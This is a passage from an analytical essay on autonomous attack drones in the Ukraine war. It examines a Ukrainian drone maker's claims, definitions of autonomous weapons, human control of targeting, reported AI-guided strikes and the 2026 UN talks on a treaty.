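Other developers had gone further in public. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that a Swedish drone chose and bombed a target within a map that people had drawn for it. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a New York Times investigation of a Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The drone was heading for propane tanks at a petrol station when it hit a wall and exploded. Experts told the Times that it was an experimental AI system. If it picked out the tanks by itself, it was working at TFL's level 3. A year earlier, Azhnyuk had estimated that the Russians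 were about a year behind Ukraine.

The company's written forecast is more cautious than its founder's remarks. TFL told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that AI would not replace operators in the next two to three years but might carry out certain standardised missions independently within five to ten. The two are compatible only if the founder's "happening as we speak" meant a few trials.

### The 10,000-fold claim

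Azhnyuk says full autonomy makes an FPV drone 10,000 times more capable. He told Latent Space how he gets there:

100 × more users × 10 × the success rate × 10 × the uses per drone = 10,000

He repeated the total to NPR in October. He also told Latent Space that an ordinary FPV drone is already about 1,000 times as useful as an artillery shell, though he called this a rough comparison. If both claims were right, one autonomous drone would be as useful as ten million shells.

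The success rate can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10 per cent or less. It can rise at most fivefold from the 20 per cent that Azhnyuk reports for Grom's hand-flown drones, and 1.4-fold from the 71 per cent he reports with the TFL-1. Reaching even those limits would require every motor to work and every warhead to explode. Azhnyuk's reasons for expecting an improvement are sound, since an autonomous drone needs no radio link and does not depend on a pilot who might panic under fire, but the TFL-1 already provides part of that improvement.

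The tenfold increase in use comes from replacing a drone that blows up with a bomber that returns. To average ten flights, a bomber must have no more than a 10 per cent chance of being lost on each one. That may be achievable, but pilots already fly bombers home by hand, so most of the increase comes from the type of drone. Autonomy adds to it only by reducing losses.

The number of people who can use a drone does not measure its effect, because more users produce more strikes only if there are drones waiting for a pilot. Azhnyuk says Ukraine's public target for 2026 is to produce 7 million FPV drones, or about 19,000 a day. If each pilot flew five a day, about 3,800 pilots could use them all. Bad weather and rest days would raise the number of pilots needed, but with a hundred times as many users, most would have nothing to fly. Autonomy can still save scarce labour, as when one pilot at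 Lasar's Group handles five bombers.

Excluding the effect of users, Azhnyuk's figures imply that each drone could be at most 50 times as effective as Grom's hand-flown drones and 14 times as effective as drones with the TFL-1. If the switch to bombers is also excluded, these limits fall to 5 and 1.4 times.

### Processors, sensors and rare cases

IEEE Spectrum's *How autonomous drone warfare is emerging in Ukraine* (2026) reports three analysts' doubts. Kate Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, is concerned about the cost of processors and the difficulty of telling soldiers from civilians. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute points to the limits of sensors, and Marc Lange points to how easily image recognition can be fooled.

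Azhnyuk replies that the hardware for full autonomy costs hundreds of dollars per drone. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) adds other expenses, including complex algorithms, large amounts of data and long testing on different battlefields. Even a few hundred dollars is a lot for a drone that flies once. If full autonomy added $300 to a $500 drone, each success would cost $800 even if every flight succeeded, slightly more than the $775 that Grom's figures imply with the TFL-1. Full autonomy would then have to justify its cost by saving pilots' time or letting crews reuse the drone. The case is stronger for a unit that succeeds half the time with the TFL-1, at $1,100 per success, because the autonomous drone would match that cost with a success rate of only 73 per cent.

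Clark's point about sensors matters because a faster processor cannot restore detail that a cheap camera never recorded. Telling a soldier from a civilian may depend on seeing whether a person is carrying a rifle or a spade. Level 3 also gives the software many more chances to be wrong. At level 1 the operator selects one object, but a drone that searches for itself must correctly reject everything that is not a target. If it mistakes one harmless object in 1,000 for a target, and its errors are independent, a search that passes 200 such objects has an 18 per cent chance of at least one false target. An enemy can raise that chance with decoys. One Ukrainian commander said the AI targeting his unit used could mistake a puddle for a vehicle, and software that makes such mistakes should not be hard to deceive deliberately.

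When a Latent Space host asked whether fog could make a drone attack the wrong thing, Azhnyuk answered that drones are much more precise than mortar fire, which can miss by half a kilometre. That is a good answer about aim, but it does not address recognition errors, such as a drone mistaking a tractor for a tank and hitting it precisely.

In the same interview he compared autonomous drones to self-driving cars, which engineers had promised since the 2000s and which still struggled with a "long tail" of rare cases. He said TFL had found at each new level that a prototype was very far from a product ready for millions of drones, and that more complex behaviour could fail in more ways. He joked that some 200 Ukrainian companies were trying to solve terminal guidance, the easiest level, and that only TFL seemed to have managed it. He thought AI coding tools might speed up work on the remaining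 levels, but gave no new date for finishing them.

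## The dispute over autonomous weapons and human control

The dispute over autonomous weapons is mainly about drones that choose their own targets. TFL has not publicly shown one that attacks anything on the ground, but Azhnyuk defends building them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, wants a treaty banning some of them.

### How the definitions apply to TFL's drones

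The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention. A person switches it on, and its sensors then trigger the strike when they detect something that fits a general "target profile", such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle. It need not use AI, and even a landmine meets the definition. A weapon does not qualify if it is autonomous only in other tasks, such as navigating or "locking on" to a target that someone has already defined. The ICRC (2026) adds that the user of an autonomous weapon cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when or where.

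The American rules are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes its definitions. Once activated, an autonomous weapon "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a homing missile that locks on after launch, is meant to attack only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but those that use force need a special certification.

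The TFL-1 is not an autonomous weapon under either definition, because the pilot selects the target. In American terms it is semi-autonomous. Losing the radio link after target lock does not change this, since the definitions depend on who chose the target, not on whether anyone can still call off the attack.

The distinction is less clear in practice. If a pilot marks a point between two cars, software that shifts the aim to one of them partly determines which one is attacked, and a tracker that loses a lorry behind trees may start following a different one. Such mistakes would not make the TFL-1 autonomous under the directive, because it classifies a semi-autonomous weapon by what the weapon is intended to attack.

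A level 3 drone is an autonomous weapon by both definitions. Adding levels 4 and 5 does not change this, because navigating and landing do not involve choosing a target. The American wording is less clear when an operator sees a column of lorries on a reconnaissance feed and sends a drone to hit any one of them. He has arguably selected a "specific target group", even though the drone picks the lorry. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the term "autonomous weapons" still had no settled meaning in July 2026, when an update of the directive was pending.

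The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. The ban would cover a TFL drone that hunted soldiers by itself, but an interceptor that hunted Shaheds by itself would probably face only restrictions. Such an interceptor would resemble weapons already in service, such as ships' guns that shoot down incoming missiles automatically. The ICRC notes that armed forces generally use autonomous weapons only against military objects, mostly where there are no civilians, and nearly always with a person watching who can intervene. TFL's current Anti-Shahed module is not an autonomous weapon, because it only points out targets to a pilot.

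### The comparison with artillery

Azhnyuk argues that even a fully autonomous drone attacks because a human decided it should. He told Latent Space that somebody sends the drone, just as somebody fires a gun, and that no gunner stops a shell 500 m from the target to decide again. The ICRC agrees that a human always decides to launch an attack, but says this means the human must also judge whether the attack is lawful, rather than leave that judgement to the machine.

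A person launching a level 3 drone knows less about what it will hit than a gunner firing a shell. The gunner picks a place, and the shell lands near it within a minute or two. A level 3 drone may fly for half an hour and then select an object that nobody on its own side has seen. A person can walk 2.5 km in that time, so civilians may have entered an area that was empty at launch.

Azhnyuk's best reply is that shells miss their targets. The half-kilometre error he gives for mortar fire puts a circle of about 0.8 km² at risk. A drone's operator may know as much as a mortar crew about who is at risk if the drone searches an area no larger than that, minutes after a reconnaissance crew has checked it. The operator knows much less if the drone searches 10 km² half an hour after the check.

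The comparison with artillery therefore works only if the operator limits where and how long the drone may search. The ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute proposed similar controls in 2020, including limits on the type of target, according to Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*. The article argues that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control when the weapon is in use.

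### Whether AI would spare civilians

Azhnyuk predicts that within five to ten years it will be immoral to use weapons without AI, because they will be more likely to cause unintended harm. He compares this to driving a car by hand on public roads, which he thinks will also become immoral.

Terminal guidance already partly supports the argument that autonomy makes strikes more humane, because better aim spares whatever is near the target, but a person still chooses the target. Level 3 would be more humane only if the software could tell targets from civilians at least as well as a pilot can. TFL has published no test showing that it can, and Kate Bondar of CSIS doubts that drones can reliably tell soldiers from civilians.

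The comparison with cars also leaves out enemy countermeasures. Soldiers use decoys and camouflage and may try to hack a weapon's software, whereas other road users rarely try to fool a self-driving car. The ICRC argues that such countermeasures make autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime.

Autonomy could increase total civilian harm if it led to more strikes, even with fewer mistakes per strike. For example, harm would rise by half if the rate of mistakes halved while the number of strikes tripled.

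Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, thinks no improvement in accuracy could settle the dispute. In NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) she calls letting an algorithm decide who lives or dies "a moral red line that we cannot cross". If machines killed fewer civilians than humans did, she would have to accept more deaths in order to keep decisions in human hands. Her objection is strongest when the target is a person, because the laws of war protect people who are wounded or trying to surrender. It has little force when an interceptor is chasing an unmanned Shahed.

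Human control does not guarantee restraint either. NPR cites a UN finding that drones caused 80 per cent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, and people controlled those drones remotely. Better software might have prevented some of these deaths if the operators hit civilians by mistake, but not if they meant to.

Azhnyuk concedes that location matters. He told Latent Space that parts of the Ukrainian front are "dead zones" that nearly all civilians have left, while an operation against terrorists among civilians calls for "a different level of responsibility". By his own figures, a drone with a range of 40 km launched 10 km behind the front could fly beyond the emptied zone, reaching 30 km into Russian-held territory, which includes occupied Ukrainian towns. In July 2026, a Russian drone apparently under AI control killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia.

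### Building first and settling the risks later

Azhnyuk accepts that a weapons maker has some responsibility for how people use its products. But he thinks a country under attack should first build what saves lives and deal with "unwanted edge cases" later. He compares this to meeting a wolf in a forest and dealing with it before consulting Greenpeace.

Andrew Hoskins, a University of Edinburgh professor who studies AI and war, partly agrees in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* He says that a country facing an existential threat will use "whatever means possible" and that international law will always clash with that to some extent.

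The wolf comparison is flawed because the weapon will still exist after the war. One of the podcast's hosts told Azhnyuk that the technology would not stay in Ukraine and that he would probably sell it to others. TFL already plans production and partnerships in several countries. Software is easy to copy, and the enemy can study it in drones that crash without exploding.

Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, warned on NPR that some are easy to buy or even build, including for criminals and other nonstate groups. There is older evidence that such weapons have spread beyond the major military powers. Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons law, quotes a 2021 report by UN experts on the civil war in Libya. The experts wrote that in March 2020 drones or autonomous weapons such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2 "hunted down" retreating forces,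 and that the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator.

Landmines are a discouraging precedent. The ICRC classes them as unsophisticated autonomous weapons and says armed forces used them with far fewer restrictions than other autonomous weapons, with unacceptable humanitarian consequences. States wrote specific rules for landmines only after this harm had occurred.

The wolf argument is much stronger for Ukraine's own use of autonomous drones during the invasion than for exports, because a buyer that is not under attack has time to settle the rare cases first.

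### Safety and the arms race

When a host asked about an AI that would command a whole battlefield, Azhnyuk said it was already technically possible. The main risk he named was "just wrong decisions", which could also kill soldiers on the AI's own side. He said it was very important to think about safety, but that this "should not slow you down", because an enemy with such a system might act a thousand times faster, and he added that the dead cannot think about the ethics of war.

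A Russian developer could make the same argument. If both sides act on it, both may field poorly tested weapons without either gaining a lasting lead. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons-technology expert at the University of Notre Dame, worries about this pressure. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), she writes that battlefield incentives may "completely push aside" human decisions about proportionate force and the protection of civilians. She thinks a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones is plausible within a few years. According to NPR, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, warned the UN in 2026 that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as the following year.

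McAuliffe's concern is a good reason for an agreement that binds both sides, but a weaker reason for Ukraine to stop alone, since Russia could keep developing its drones. Still, Azhnyuk's argument does not justify skipping tests. A drone that attacks a puddle or a decoy is wasted, so much of the testing that makes a weapon safer also makes it more effective. Safety and effectiveness conflict mainly over civilians, because a drone can be effective against soldiers and still endanger everyone else nearby.

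### Tools and mass attacks

Azhnyuk also argues that the danger is not specific to AI. People can use a knife for surgery or for murder, and he told NPR the same problem has existed "since the invention of fire or steel". He said a human ultimately decides how to use the tool. He called his drones "just sort of calculators", no more likely to rebel than a warehouse full of shells.

That answers the fear of a robot uprising, but few objections to autonomous weapons depend on one. At level 3, the tool also makes part of the decision that Azhnyuk assigns to the human. Governments do not treat all tools alike, either. They let shops sell kitchen knives but restrict explosives, because one person can do far more harm with explosives.

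Azhnyuk's warning about China shows how much harm a single order might do. He told Latent Space that freighters or tens of thousands of unmanned submarines could carry millions of autonomous drones to any coast, such as Taiwan's or California's, and that the drones could fly 200 to 300 km inland. He said so many factories could make these weapons that a pre-emptive strike would fail, and that the West lacked the technology and industry to intercept them.

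Azhnyuk presents this as a possibility, and he has a commercial interest in the remedy he proposes, which is more money and talent for Western defence. At an assumed $1,000 each, a million of the drones would cost $1 billion, far less than a modern aircraft carrier, though the vessels would add to the total. If he is right about the danger, it is a reason both to build defences and to control who can obtain such drones.

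### The human in the loop and Ukraine's rules

Many proposals for controlling autonomous weapons keep a "human in the loop", a person who must approve each attack. Hoskins told UNITED24 Media that this is "a nonsensical argument", because the speed and authority of AI put the person under constant pressure to agree with it.

As an example, Azhnyuk described a system that goes through all the available data, proposes 1,027 targets and asks an officer to press "Okay". He thought the US military had already reached roughly this stage in its operation against Iran. Checking every target would take an officer about 17 hours at one minute each. At ten seconds each, it would take less than three hours, but the officer could do little more than glance at each target.

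Hoskins's criticism applies less to the TFL-1, because its pilot finds the target on the video feed before the computer takes over. It would apply more to a drone that proposed targets and waited for approval, particularly if one person supervised many drones.

It is unclear what Ukraine's rules require. UNITED24 Media reports that the defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires humans to verify targets "in the final stages of interception". The same article says Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons. Both could be true if the ministry has an operational rule but the government has no wider policy. The word "interception" may also mean the rule covers only drones that attack other aircraft. The article does not name the document that contains the ban.

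If the ban covers strikes on the ground, Ukrainian units are not allowed to use the full autonomy that Azhnyuk describes. The TFL-1 would probably comply, since the pilot checks the target when the drone locks onto it. If the video then fails, however, the TFL-1 might not comply under a strict reading of "final stages".

At least one Ukrainian team may already have used full autonomy. UNITED24 Media, citing New Scientist, reports that ten AI-controlled quadcopters flew at Russian positions near Bakhmut in 2024 with no video or other link to an operator. "Everything it sees will be killed," said Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone engineer. Pilots who later sent drones to inspect the area found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. UNITED24 Media describes the soldiers as the first killed by fully autonomous weapons.

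Kokhanovskyy, who works in the defence industry, is the only source for the account, which does not concern TFL. Later flights could show the damage, but not whether the drones had recognised the soldiers or hit them by chance. The claim to be first is also uncertain. The UN experts described a similar attack in Libya four years earlier, although the passage Article 36 quotes does not mention deaths.

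### The UN talks

As of December 2026, no treaty dealt specifically with autonomous weapons. The latest attempt to start negotiating one was a conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to limit machines that kill without human control. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

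*You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and that delegates met informally to get round its veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. EU diplomats said that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) cites a count by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, in which 130 countries support a binding treaty and only about a dozen oppose one.

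On the last morning, the delegates announced a compromise under which states will "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons and a group of government experts will report back in 2028. The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, and the ICRC had asked for one within a year.

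Russia's conduct supports Azhnyuk's claim that Ukraine's enemy will not wait. But Russia was not the only obstacle, because the United States and several of its allies also resisted. Three days after the talks ended, the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, took the issue to the UN Security Council. In *ICRC president*, Spoljaric (2026) said that no weapon should put the fighting "beyond the limits of human control".

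A treaty on the ICRC's terms would not affect the TFL-1, but it would prohibit a level 3 drone that hunts soldiers. Until states agree on a treaty, the general laws of war apply to both drones. Hinds told NPR that under those laws the commander remains accountable for an unlawful attack, because nobody can hold a machine accountable.
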